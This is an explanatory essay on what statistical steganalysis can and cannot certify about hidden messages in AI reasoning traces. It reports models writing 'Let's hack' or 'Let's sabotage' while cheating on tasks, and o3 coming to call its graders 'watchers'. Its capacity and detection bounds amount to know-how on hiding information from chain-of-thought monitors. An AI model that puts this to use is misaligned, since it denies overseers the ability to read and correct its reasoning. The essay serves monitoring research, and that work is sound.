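# What steganalysis theory can certify about hidden messages in model reasoning

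## Chains of thought and the ways a message could be hidden in them

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers read this text, called the chain of thought or reasoning trace, for signs that a model is making mistakes, cheating on its task or acting against its instructions. Reading it helps only if the text means what it appears to mean. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside innocent-looking material, and steganalysis is the study of detecting such messages. Both fields developed around people who hid messages in letters, photographs and sound files. Researchers now ask whether a model's chain of thought could also contain hidden messages.

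### How a model writes, and how much room it has

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Two runs on the same question therefore rarely produce the same chain of thought, even when both reach the right answer.

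Entropy measures how uncertain each draw is. In bits, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible tokens. Suppose a model has written "I need to make a" and four words can come before "plan": "clear" with probability 1/2, "sound" with 1/4, and "firm" and "robust" with 1/8 each. The entropy is 1.75 bits. After "The capital of France is", one word might have probability 0.99 and another 0.01, which gives an entropy of about 0.08 bits.

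Entropy matters here because a message can be hidden in the choice of a word when several are possible. Suppose the next word would be "clear" with probability 1/2, "sound" with probability 1/4, and "firm" or "robust" with probability 1/8 each. A person who wants to send a random-looking string of bits can write "clear" if the string begins with 0, "sound" if it begins with 10, "firm" for 110 and "robust" for 111. A reader with the same table recovers an average of 1.75 bits from the word, and over many such sentences each word appears exactly as often as it would have without a message. Unlike this person, a model writing its own trace does not control which word is drawn, so it could send a message this way only by shifting its probabilities until the wanted word came out nearly every time.

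Open draws are a minority in real traces. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) examined a million tokens of model reasoning and found that most had low entropy and a few had high entropy. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) cites a figure of roughly 20% for the high-entropy share, mostly connectives such as "wait" and "thus". Some of these words steer the argument, so a sender could not swap them freely. A sender would look instead for positions like those *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points to, where the candidates mean nearly the same thing, such as "company" and "company's", and the choice has little effect on the reasoning that follows.

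People disagree about how much information such choices add up to. In a discussion of *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025), one commenter listed eight adjectives that could go before "plan" and counted 3 bits, which is right if all eight are equally likely. 1a3orn replied that the adjectives already differ in meaning, since a plan can be reasonable without being robust, and asked why a model would build a separate code on top of distinctions it already uses. The reply is a fair reason to doubt that such a code would arise by itself, but the choice of adjective could still carry one.

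### Why developers read the text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give a reason to expect the text to be informative. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer architecture, a stack of layers through which information moves upwards as the model computes each token. A late layer's results can get back to the early layers only if the model writes them down as a token and reads that token at the next position. A long enough series of steps that each depend on the previous one must therefore pass through the text, which acts as working memory.

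Models need to write things down because of their architecture, but what they write is readable because developers first train them on human text. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could start using tokens whose meanings nobody else can decode. They also note that models often write more than the task requires. Models that exploited a flaw in a test or sabotaged a task have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their traces, which lets a reader catch misconduct that the actions alone might not reveal.

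*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, says that language models are commonly used to review other models' actions, chains of thought or both. It also reports that many of the properties that make this review work are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) explain in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* how a clean trace can be used to rule out some harmful tasks. If a model needs written working to do a task, and its trace contains none, then the model is not doing the task. This argument fails if the model can do that working inside text that seems to be about something else.

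### The prisoners' problem

The standard model of hidden communication comes from Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, who published it in 1984. Two accomplices in separate prison cells need to agree on an escape plan by letter. The warden's agents carry the letters, and he allows the exchange only if he can read everything in them. He also hopes to pass off a forged or altered letter as genuine. The prisoners therefore have to hide the plan from him and be able to tell each other's letters from his.

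The field now calls one prisoner the sender, the other the receiver, the warden the auditor, and the harmless letter the cover text. The shared key is whatever the prisoners know and the warden does not, for instance that only the first word of each line counts. Theorists usually assume that the auditor knows the general method and lacks only the key, because a scheme that depends on keeping the method secret fails once somebody guesses it.

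Encryption would keep a prisoner's plan secret, but a page of cipher would reveal that there was a secret, and the warden would stop the letters. Steganography aims to give the warden no reason to suspect anything. Later theorists defined this aim exactly by comparing the probabilities of texts with and without a hidden message. A sender can also use both techniques by first encrypting a message, which makes it look like random bits, and then hiding the result.

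In a chain of thought, the sender is the model as it writes, and the receiver may be another model or the same model a few hundred tokens later. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) assign the auditor's role to whoever oversees the model. The prisoners had to agree on a key before their arrest, but a model that writes to itself uses the same network to write and to read, so a habit formed in training could serve as the key. A developer with a copy of that network can run it at will, but would still have to find out which of its many habits, if any, was a code.

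### Three behaviours that go by similar names

A lamp is initially off and receives five instructions: keep, flip, flip, keep, flip. Its states after each instruction are, in order, off, on, off, off, on.

In hidden messaging, the model places information it already has inside text that looks innocent. For example, the model is given the states of the five lamps and writes a five-sentence soup recipe, with one word in italics in the second sentence and one in the fifth. A receiver who knows that italics mean "on" can read the states from the recipe, but the model did not use the recipe to compute anything.

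In illegible reasoning, the model computes in visibly strange text that readers cannot follow, and it makes no attempt to disguise this. For example, the model is given only the instructions and writes "moss tarn moss moss tarn", where "moss" means off and "tarn" means on. It works out each word from the previous word and the next instruction, so the text is part of the computation.

In steganographic reasoning, a model works through one problem in text that appears to be about another. Suppose the model gets the lamp instructions along with a question about what to put in a rucksack. It tries five packings and includes the tent whenever the lamp is on. To work out the lamp's next state, it checks whether the last packing included the tent. To a reader, the text looks like ordinary reasoning about what to pack. Schulz and colleagues found that, on most of their tasks, steganographic reasoning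 was much harder for models to learn than either of the other two behaviours. The exception was a packing task much like this one, where some models did learn it. That task involves many arbitrary choices, which make it convenient for hiding information.

The rucksack example also shows why a correct answer proves little. Schulz and colleagues point out that a Transformer can keep a simple running count like this without writing anything down. A model might therefore track the lamp internally and merely copy its states into the packings, which would again be hidden messaging. To tell the difference, an experimenter has to check whether the model relies on what it wrote, for example by altering one packing and seeing whether the error carries through to the answer.

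Papers use the terms "encoded reasoning" and "steganographic reasoning" inconsistently. Schulz and colleagues reserve "encoded reasoning" for reasoning that is illegible but undisguised, and note that another group calls this a steganographic chain of thought. Anwar and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably for any trace that a monitor cannot understand but the model can still use. An experiment in which a model learns to reason in gibberish therefore counts as steganographic reasoning under the broad usage. Under the narrow usage, which requires disguise, it shows only that the model can reason in text a monitor cannot understand.

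### Reasoning that is not in the text

All three behaviours leave something in the text that an auditor could in principle find, but two others do not. A model may omit a consideration that shaped its answer and write a tidy justification instead, which researchers call an unfaithful chain of thought. It may also reason in the numerical activity of its layers and write nothing about it.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitoring failure. In the first, the trace lacks the information a monitor would need to predict what the model will do. In the second, the information is present, but neither people nor other models can easily understand it. In the third, the information is clear in the trace, but the monitor still gets it wrong. Steganalysis can help with the second kind but not the first, because no analysis of a text can recover information the text does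 not contain.

Silent reasoning is a separate and growing concern. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without a chain of thought as they get better at predicting text, and that some changes of architecture have the same effect. They also found that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, can give the model more control over what its trace shows. Even a perfect test for hidden messages would therefore cover only part of what developers worry about, and perhaps a shrinking part.

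### The odd words in o3's traces

The best-known example of text that might be a code comes from o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. Its traces are mostly terse English, but some contain passages such as "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". Anwar and colleagues open their paper with a trace from o3 and say it is unclear whether the word choice is benign or an attempt at encoded reasoning.

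1a3orn lists six explanations, which can overlap. The words might belong to a more efficient private language. They might be accidents of training, because reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt a little more likely, including words that contributed nothing. They might be filler that breaks up a repetitive train of thought. They might also come from deliberate concealment, gradual drift away from ordinary usage, or conflict between different tendencies within the model.

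Deleting the words could help distinguish between some of these explanations. It should hurt the model's performance badly if the words help it reason, but have little or no effect if they are accidents. However, as another commenter on the post observed, a model that has grown used to such words may do worse without them simply because the text has become unfamiliar.

Later evidence suggests that the repeated words are accidental. Participants in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a later post on the same question, report that "overshadow" appears in o3's reasoning up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. They also report that the odd vocabulary is more common on a set of science questions than in tests for scheming, although a model would have little use for a code that conceals misconduct when answering science questions. One participant, who had worked on the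 original study of these traces, adds that the long repetitions seem to come almost entirely from safety training late in o3's development.

Words that look normal are harder to dismiss. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026) followed terms such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" through part of o3's training. The model used them more often as training went on, and increasingly to refer to whoever or whatever might be grading or overseeing it. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these terms, whereas "illusions illusions" is easy to notice. This looks like drift in meaning, and nothing in their account suggests that the model was trying to hide anything. Still, it shows that strangeness is a poor guide to hidden messages, because strange passages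 may be meaningless and a well-hidden message would look normal.

### Three claims an auditor might make

An auditor who claims to have found a message in a trace like o3's can best support the claim by producing the message and the rule for reading it. Without these, the auditor can show that the text differs from innocent text in a way that chance would rarely produce, which requires knowing what innocent text looks like. The claim could still be a false alarm, because anyone who tries enough rules on enough text will eventually find an apparent message.

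A different claim is that the channel can carry at most a certain number of bits. Suppose a trace contains ten independent choices like the one before "plan", and nothing else in it can vary. A sender who keeps to the usual word frequencies can pass at most 17.5 bits on average. A sender who uses all four words equally often can pass 20, but then "robust" appears twice as often as usual, and an auditor with enough traces might notice. The limit holds whether or not anyone is sending a message. It may be less reassuring than it sounds, since 17.5 bits are enough to identify one entry in a list of about 185,000.

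Developers would most like to claim that a chain of thought contains no hidden message. That claim covers every rule and every key for hiding one, including those nobody has thought of. A null result, in which a test finds nothing, is evidence only against the messages that the test would probably have caught. Someone who reads o3's traces and sees no code has ruled out, at most, the codes that a reader would recognise.

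## How well the best possible detector can do

A reader who finds nothing odd in a chain of thought may have missed a message that a sharper reader would catch. But there is a statistical limit on how well any reader can detect hidden messages, whether that reader is a person, a trained classifier or a model not yet built. The limit depends on how much the probability distribution of the text changes when a message is hidden in it.

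### Two distributions and two kinds of mistake

Theorists treat detection as a choice between two explanations of a text x. Either the text is innocent and comes from the cover distribution, P_C, or it carries a hidden message and comes from the stego distribution, P_S. The auditor knows neither the message nor the shared key, so P_S averages over all the messages and keys the sender might use. An auditor who knew the key would usually find detection much easier.

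A detector's false-alarm rate, α, is the share of innocent texts that it flags. Its miss rate, β, is the share of stego texts (texts with a hidden message) that it fails to flag, and its power is 1 − β. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags every text has a power of 1 but also a false-alarm rate of 1.

Suppose the four adjectives before "plan" normally have probabilities of 1/2 for "clear", 1/4 for "sound", and 1/8 each for "firm" and "robust", but a sender uses them equally often. An auditor who sees one adjective and flags it if it is "firm" or "robust" has a false-alarm rate of 1/4 and a power of 1/2.

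### The likelihood-ratio test

The likelihood ratio of a text x, L(x) = P_S(x)/P_C(x), is the text's probability with a hidden message divided by its probability without one. The ratio is 1/2 for "clear", 1 for "sound", and 2 for "firm" and "robust". A likelihood-ratio test flags every text whose ratio is at or above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and less power.

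Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no test has more power than the likelihood-ratio test without also having more false alarms. Flagging a text x adds P_C(x) to the false-alarm rate and P_S(x) to the power, so the likelihood ratio is the power gained per unit of false alarm. The auditor therefore gets the most power by flagging the texts with the highest ratios first and continuing until the false-alarm rate reaches its limit. If always flagging the last text would exceed the limit, the auditor can flag it only some of the time, at random.

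Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, a set of lecture notes, gives a short proof. Let T(x) be 1 if the likelihood-ratio test with threshold Δ flags x and 0 if it does not, and let T′(x) be the same for any rival. Then for every text

(T(x) − T′(x)) × (P_S(x) − Δ·P_C(x)) ≥ 0.

When the right-hand bracket is zero or positive, T flags the text, so the left-hand bracket cannot be negative. When the right-hand bracket is negative, T passes the text, so the left-hand bracket cannot be positive. Summing over all texts gives

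power of T − power of T′ ≥ Δ × (false-alarm rate of T − false-alarm rate of T′).

If the rival has no more false alarms than T, the right side is at least zero, so T has at least as much power. The proof doesn't depend on how the rival works, so it covers detectors that use intuition or neural networks as well as those that use formulas.

### Total variation distance and accuracy

The total variation distance, TV, between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. It equals half the sum of |P_S(x) − P_C(x)| over all texts x, which is 1/4 for the adjectives. A detector flags some set of texts. Its power is the probability of that set under P_S, and its false-alarm rate is the probability of that set under P_C, so its power minus its false-alarm rate cannot exceed TV. A likelihood-ratio test with threshold 1 reaches this maximum because it flags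 exactly the texts that are at least as probable under P_S as under P_C. The smallest possible value of α + β is therefore 1 − TV.

Now suppose that innocent and stego texts are equally common, which statisticians call equal priors. Accuracy is then

½(1 − α) + ½(1 − β) = ½ + ½(power − false-alarm rate),

which is at most (1 + TV)/2. An auditor who sees a single adjective can be right at most 62.5% of the time. El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Steganography in Multimedia*, start from the same result but define the "probability of detection" as 1 − α − β. On their scale a coin-flipper scores 0, whereas its accuracy is 50%.

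Overlap makes the formula easier to picture. If TV is 0.1, the two distributions share 0.9 of their probability, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) shows for distributions in general. It is as if the innocent writer and the sender drew nine texts in ten from a shared pool and the tenth from separate pools of their own. The best test is right half the time on texts from the shared pool and always right on the rest, so its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 55%.

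Evidence builds up over a longer text, such as the trace with ten independent choices. A sender who uses all four adjectives equally often, instead of at their usual frequencies, gains 2.5 bits per trace but becomes much easier to detect. The best test checks whether "firm" and "robust" together outnumber "clear", and tosses a coin if they tie. It is right about 82% of the time on one trace, and more than 99% of the time on ten traces taken together.

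An auditor may face priors far more lopsided than the equal ones that are convenient for theory. The posterior odds that a text carries a message equal the prior odds times the text's likelihood ratio. If one trace in a thousand carries a message and the auditor sees only the word "robust", the chance of a message rises from about 0.1% to about 0.2%. A flag at that threshold is nearly always a false alarm, even though no better test exists.

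### Cachin's definition of security

TV gives the exact limit, but it is awkward to compute for long texts because it does not simply add up from one word to the next. Relative entropy does add up over independent pieces of text. For two distributions P and Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

Relative entropy is the average of the log-likelihood ratio when P is the true distribution. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

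Christian Cachin used relative entropy to define security for steganography in a 1998 conference paper, with a journal version in 2004. He treated the warden's task as the choice between P_C and P_S described above. A system is ε-secure if D(P_C‖P_S) is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same definition to text that language models generate.

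Cachin's definition limits what an auditor can catch without ever accusing an innocent writer. Such an auditor must pass every text that has any chance of being innocent. Let s be the probability that a stego text is also one of these. The auditor misses all such texts, so β ≥ s. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, and therefore, summing over the texts that P_C allows,

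−D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) ln(P_S(x)/P_C(x)) ≤ ln Σ P_S(x) = ln s ≤ ln β.

If an auditor allows no false alarms, the miss rate β is therefore at least e^(−ε), or 2^(−ε) if ε is in bits. At ε = 0.02 nats, the auditor misses at least 98% of the texts that contain a message.

Tolerating a few false alarms does not help much. No way of processing a text can increase relative entropy, and reducing it to the verdict "flag" or "pass" is a way of processing it. The relative entropy between the verdicts on innocent and stego texts therefore cannot exceed ε either:

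α ln(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/β) ≤ ε.

With α at 1% and ε at 0.02 nats, the best possible detector has a power of at most about 4.4%, so a developer who ran it and found nothing would learn very little.

### Which way round the relative entropy goes

D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ, and authors differ in which one they use. Cachin uses D(P_C‖P_S), which averages over innocent texts, as do Qi and colleagues. El-Arsh and colleagues use D(P_S‖P_C), which averages over texts with a message. They also define ε differently, as the sender's ceiling on TV, which they enforce by keeping the relative entropy below 2ε². An ε of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a relative entropy of 0.02 nats in their paper and 0.1 units in Cachin's definition.

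The two directions of the divergence can differ greatly, as a practical problem with language models shows. A model may write "anything" as the two tokens "any" and "thing", but a receiver who re-tokenizes the text may read it as the single token "anything" and decode the wrong message. Some earlier schemes avoid this by deleting any candidate token that is the beginning of another candidate. Suppose "any" has probability 0.02 at some position, and the scheme deletes it and scales up the rest. Then D(P_S‖P_C) is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02 nats, but D(P_C‖P_S) is infinite because innocent writers sometimes use a token there that the sender never does.

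The relative entropy here is infinite, but TV is only 0.02, so the best accuracy on that one position is 51%. The infinite value means that an auditor who sees "any" there can be sure that this scheme did not produce the text. Although low relative entropy proves that detection is hard, detection can also be hard when relative entropy is high. Qi and colleagues reject token deletion because it changes the probabilities. Their method groups the ambiguous tokens, hides the message in the choice of group, and uses a random-number generator that sender and receiver share to pick a token within that group.

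The same reasoning limits any attempt to certify that a text is clean. If a detector never misses a hidden message, every text it passes must have probability zero under P_S. If D(P_C‖P_S) is finite, those texts also have probability zero under P_C, so the detector flags every innocent text. An auditor who reads only the text can therefore be certain that it has no hidden message only if the sender would never write that text. If the sender can produce any text that an innocent writer can, the auditor can never be certain that an innocent text is clean.

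### From one trace to a hundred

Pinsker's inequality turns relative entropy into a limit on TV:

TV ≤ √(D/2).

The bound holds for relative entropy in either direction, because TV is symmetric. If the relative entropy is 0.02 nats per trace, TV is at most √0.01 = 0.1, and no detector can be right more than 55% of the time on one trace. That is close to guessing, but an auditor can gather more traces.

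Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* studies how to combine evidence from many objects to detect hidden messages more reliably. When traces are independent, the probability of a whole batch is the product of the probabilities of its members, so likelihood ratios multiply and their logarithms add. The best detector then sums the traces' log-likelihood ratios and compares the total with a threshold. Even a trace that only weakly favours a message raises the total.

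Relative entropy, being an average log-likelihood ratio, adds up in the same way. A hundred independent traces at 0.02 nats each give 2 nats. Pinsker's inequality now says only that TV is at most 1, which is true of any two distributions. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality remains useful here:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−D)).

At a KL divergence of 2 nats, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality limits the total variation distance (TV) to at most 0.93 and the detector's accuracy to at most about 96%. *On f-Divergences* (2018) finds that Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter limit up to 1.594 nats, and that Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter above that.

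Both bounds are upper limits, and the best detector may do much worse than either. The gap depends on the shape of the distributions. For example, suppose the evidence in each trace can be summarized by a score that is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that a hidden message raises the average score by 0.2. The relative entropy is then exactly 0.02 nats in both directions, and one can calculate the best accuracy directly.

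| Independent traces | Total relative entropy (nats) | Ceiling on accuracy, Pinsker | Ceiling on accuracy, Bretagnolle–Huber | Best accuracy with bell-curve scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 55.0% | 57.0% | 54.0% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 65.8% | 71.3% | 62.4% |
| 100 | 2 | none | 96.5% | 84.1% |
| 400 | 8 | none | 99.99% | 97.7% |

Pooling works because the signal grows faster than the noise. Hidden messages that raise the score of a single trace by 0.2, or one-fifth of a standard deviation, raise the total score over a hundred traces by 20. The standard deviation grows only from 1 for a single trace to 10 for the total, so the shift in the total is two standard deviations.

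Over very many traces, the two directions of relative entropy determine how fast the two kinds of error can shrink. If the auditor holds the false-alarm rate fixed, the best achievable miss rate shrinks roughly as e^(−n·D(P_C‖P_S)), where n is the number of traces. If the auditor holds the miss rate fixed instead, the best achievable false-alarm rate shrinks roughly as e^(−n·D(P_S‖P_C)). Cachin's ε therefore limits how fast the miss rate can fall as n grows when the false-alarm rate is fixed.

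This rule is only approximate for the batch sizes an auditor might use. By this rule, an auditor needs about 350 traces to miss only one batch in a thousand at 0.02 nats per trace. In the bell-curve example, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the auditor actually needs about 730. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) notes that statisticians have fully characterised the error of the best test for a single sample and in the limit of infinitely many. A batch of a few hundred traces lies between those cases, so an auditor would do better to calculate error rates directly than to rely on the limiting formula.

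Auditors of images usually cannot compute exact likelihood ratios. *Transformers for Pooled Steganalysis* (2025) describes the common substitute, which is to run a detector trained on single objects on each object in the batch and combine the outputs with a pooling function. Adding the outputs is a natural choice if either every object in the batch has a message or none does. A sender can break that assumption by hiding messages in only some of the objects. If each trace in the bell-curve example had only a one-in-ten chance of carrying a message, the relative entropy per trace would fall by a factor of about a hundred, and the auditor would need about a hundred times as many traces for the same accuracy.

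Ker found that in many situations a sender should not spread a message across all the available objects. Ker also found that the amount a sender can safely hide grows only as the square root of the number of objects, now known as the square root law.

### Why pooling gains nothing at epsilon zero

If ε is zero, P_C and P_S are the same distribution. Every text then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the logarithm of that ratio, which is the evidence the text contributes, is 0. The total evidence is still 0 after a million independent traces. Any detector's power therefore equals its false-alarm rate, so a detector that flags 5% of innocent batches also flags 5% of the batches with messages.

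This is possible with ordinary-looking text. The sender who let random-looking bits pick the adjective before "plan" left the word frequencies unchanged. In the language-model version, which Qi and colleagues describe as sampling driven by the message, the model computes its usual probabilities at each step, and software selects the token using the encrypted message instead of ordinary random numbers.

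The zero has to hold for the batch as a whole, and a careless sender can have perfect security for each trace alone but not for two traces together. Suppose the sender hides the same random-looking string in every trace through the choice of ten adjectives. Any one trace looks innocent to an auditor who does not know the string. But the same ten adjectives appear in every trace, whereas only about one in 43,000 pairs of innocent traces would match on all ten. The earlier sum of 100 × 0.02 nats does not apply here because it assumed that the traces were independent. The sender can remove the repetition, and the auditor's advantage, by encrypting each message afresh.

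### What the limits assume

These limits apply to every detector that uses only the text. More training data or a better architecture may bring a detector closer to the limits but cannot take it past them. The limits do not apply to an auditor who also experiments on the model, for instance by altering a trace and checking whether the answer changes, because such experiments provide evidence that the text does not contain.

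The theory also assumes that the auditor fully knows both distributions and has unlimited computing time. El-Arsh and colleagues design their sender against the best possible detector because the sender does not know which one the eavesdropper will use. For a real auditor, any gap in knowledge of the distributions or shortage of computing power makes detection harder. Cryptographers exploit limits on computing power to hide messages that an unlimited detector could find.

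The ceilings therefore still hold for an auditor who knows less, but that auditor can only guess how high they are. The 55% figure depends on an assumed leak of 0.02 nats per trace, and nobody can measure that leak without knowing P_C and P_S. An auditor of photographs can at least collect examples from a camera, but Anwar and colleagues argue that no comparable reference distribution is available for language model reasoning.

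## How much can be hidden before detection becomes likely

A sender can use the auditor's calculation in reverse to find how much can be hidden within a chosen limit on detectability, such as 0.02 nats of relative entropy over the whole trace. The amount depends mostly on whether the sender can reproduce the cover distribution exactly. If the sender can, it grows in proportion to the text's length, up to the text's entropy. Otherwise, it grows only with the square root of the length.

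### The square root law

In 1996, the security researcher Ross Anderson suspected that the share of symbols a sender can safely alter falls as the cover text gets longer, perhaps to zero (quoted in Filler, 2011, *Imperfect Stegosystems*). A longer cover gives the sender more places to hide things, but it also gives the auditor a better estimate of the cover's statistics.

A short calculation shows how fast it falls. Suppose a trace has n tokens, each an independent draw from a distribution P. The sender replaces a fraction g of them with tokens from another distribution, Q, at positions that only the sender and receiver know. For the auditor, every token then comes from the mixture (1 − g)P + gQ. Let r(x) = Q(x)/P(x) − 1. For small g, the relative entropy per token is

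−Σ P(x) ln(1 + g·r(x)) ≈ −g Σ P(x)·r(x) + (g²/2) Σ P(x)·r(x)².

The first sum on the right is zero, because P(x)·r(x) = Q(x) − P(x) and each distribution adds up to 1. Whatever the replacement adds to some words, it takes away from others. Only the squared term remains, so over n tokens

D ≈ n·g²·C/2, where C = Σ (Q(x) − P(x))²/P(x).

Halving the fraction of altered tokens therefore cuts the evidence to a quarter. If the sender's limit is ε, the number of tokens that the sender can alter is

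g·n = √(2εn/C).

For a 10,000-token trace with ε = 0.02 nats and C = 1, g is 0.002, so 20 tokens can be altered. Making the trace four times as long only doubles that number, to 40.

Detection becomes likely when the sender has altered only a small fraction of the trace. With the same constant, altering 200 tokens, or 2% of the total, gives a relative entropy of 2 nats, and the best detector is right about 84% of the time. With 400 altered tokens, it is right about 98% of the time.

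The constant C depends on how much the replacements differ from what they replace. For the four adjectives before "plan", replacing the usual frequencies with equal ones gives C = 3/8. The sender could then replace about 33 adjectives in 10,000.

Filler proves three results for a text with only two symbols as n grows. If g·√n grows without limit, an auditor can push both error rates towards zero just by counting how often one symbol appears. If g·√n shrinks to zero, the relative entropy does too, and if g·√n settles at a constant, the relative entropy also settles at a constant.

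Symbols in real text depend on one another. Filler extends the law to Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before. The extension assumes that the sender alters each symbol without regard to its neighbours and that the alterations disturb the cover's statistics. Some pair of neighbouring symbols then becomes more or less common, and an auditor can detect the sender by counting that pair, without knowing the rest of the cover distribution. Language has much longer dependencies, which may well help the auditor. Filler expects that a scheme that preserved the statistics of pairs would probably be detectable in the statistics of larger groups.

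If one token in ten is altered and C = 1, a 10,000-token trace leaks only 0.005 nats per token but 50 nats in total, which makes detection nearly certain. Cachin called a system perfectly secure if the leak per symbol tends to zero as the sequence gets longer. Wang and Moulin (2008), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, criticise this definition because the total leak can still grow without limit, in which case the auditor's error rate tends to zero.

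### From altered tokens to hidden bits

A sender who alters 20 tokens can convey information through their positions as well as their content. There are about 2²⁰⁵ ways to choose 20 positions out of 10,000, so the choice could convey up to 205 bits.

The receiver does not need to know which tokens the sender altered. Suppose three positions hold the bits a, b and c. The receiver reads the first message bit as 0 if a and c agree and 1 if they differ, and reads the second the same way from b and c. Changing a flips only the first message bit, changing b flips only the second, and changing c flips both, so the sender never has to change more than one position. Filler notes that codes of this kind raise the safe payload from the order of √n to the order of √n·log n, which is still far below n.

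Experiments on images agree with the law. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), Ker, Pevný and colleagues tested three real hiding methods, and the results followed the law closely. In one of these results, which Filler reprints, the largest payload that left a detector with a 10% error rate grew as the 0.53 power of a JPEG image's size, where the law predicts 0.5. Vlasov's *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (2019), a student project at Oxford, tested the law again on two sets of images with newer hiding and detection methods. The law still held, though √n·log n also appeared to fit the results.

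All these methods alter an existing image, and nobody knows the exact distribution of images. A language model instead generates its own text by sampling from a probability distribution that it computes.

### Senders who can match the distribution

When Q equals P, the constant C is zero, and the sender can replace every token without leaving evidence. In *The square root law of steganography*, Ker (2017) therefore limits the law to imperfect systems. For perfect ones, capacity grows linearly with the size of the cover.

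Wang and Moulin prove that a sender can match the distribution exactly and still hide an amount proportional to n. Their sender starts from a cover text made of independent symbols and may change it only up to a set limit. They begin with a code that preserves how often each symbol appears but might leave a pattern in the order of the symbols. To remove any such pattern, the sender and receiver share a secret random shuffle. The sender shuffles the cover, hides the message and then undoes the shuffle. When symbols are independent, every ordering of the same symbols is equally likely, and the secret shuffle makes this true of the altered text too.

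Wang and Moulin also mention a simpler case, in which the sender is free to write the cover text and only has to produce texts with the same probabilities as real covers. They didn't rely on this case because many senders have no control over the cover, and because sampling from a distribution as complicated as that of real covers seemed highly impractical. Language models have weakened both objections, because a model writes the text itself and computes the probability of every possible next token at each step.

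In *Reliable Deniable Communication*, Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013) advise taking the square root law "with a pinch of salt". They think the linear and square-root results differ mainly because researchers disagree about which hiding algorithms are realistic.

### A model writing its own trace

For a chain of thought, "innocent text" most naturally means whatever the model would have written without a message, so the model's own token probabilities define the cover distribution. Qi and colleagues describe a message-driven sampling method that reproduces this distribution exactly, so the amount that can be hidden grows linearly with the length of the text.

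A model that does not control its sampler could match the usual distribution of text only by making each word it wants certain to be chosen, while keeping every word at its usual rate across all the messages it might send. The text would look normal, but an auditor who could also read the token probabilities might notice that normally uncertain word choices had become predictable.

Linear hiding requires a very close match to the original distribution. A second model that imitates the first for a whole 10,000-token trace can differ from it by only two millionths of a nat per token if the total is to stay within 0.02 nats. A less precise imitator must either confine the message to a small share of the tokens, where the square root law applies again, or run a high risk of detection. A model that samples from its own probabilities avoids this problem because it has no other distribution to match.

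The amount a model could hide depends on the entropy of its reasoning trace. At an average of 0.5 bits per token, a 10,000-token trace has 5,000 bits of entropy, enough for about 625 characters of plain text at 8 bits each. A trace would have that average if one token in five had 2.5 bits of entropy and the rest had almost none. A sender who alters 20 tokens has 205 bits available, enough for about 25 characters.

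| Tokens in the trace | Tokens a sender can alter within 0.02 nats (C = 1) | Bits their positions can carry | Ceiling for a sender who matches the distribution (0.5 bits per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 10 | 91 | 1,250 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 205 | 5,000 |
| 40,000 | 40 | 452 | 20,000 |

### Auditors who do not know the background

The safe message length can also grow linearly when the auditor is unsure what normal traffic looks like. Che and colleagues study a sender whose signals look like noise on a communication line. If the auditor knows the exact noise level, the safe message length grows as √n. If the auditor knows only that the noise level lies within some range, it can grow as n, because the signals could pass for slightly more noise within that range. Similarly, if an auditor of text knows only that "robust" fills between 12% and 14% of the gaps before "plan", a sender can raise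 its frequency from 12.5% to 13.5% and stay within that range however long the text becomes.

An auditor may be able to learn the background noise level. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier work in which the auditor measures the noise when nobody is sending, and the square root law applies again. The paper then shows that a sender can escape the law if a separate transmitter broadcasts interference whose strength changes at random from one period to the next. Measurements from quiet periods then no longer indicate the noise level in a period when a message may be sent.

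In reasoning traces, a quiet period would be text that the auditor knows to be innocent, and the changing interference would be the differences between questions. Word frequencies in traces about chemistry would be a poor guide to what is normal in traces about tax law.

### A ceiling for every scheme

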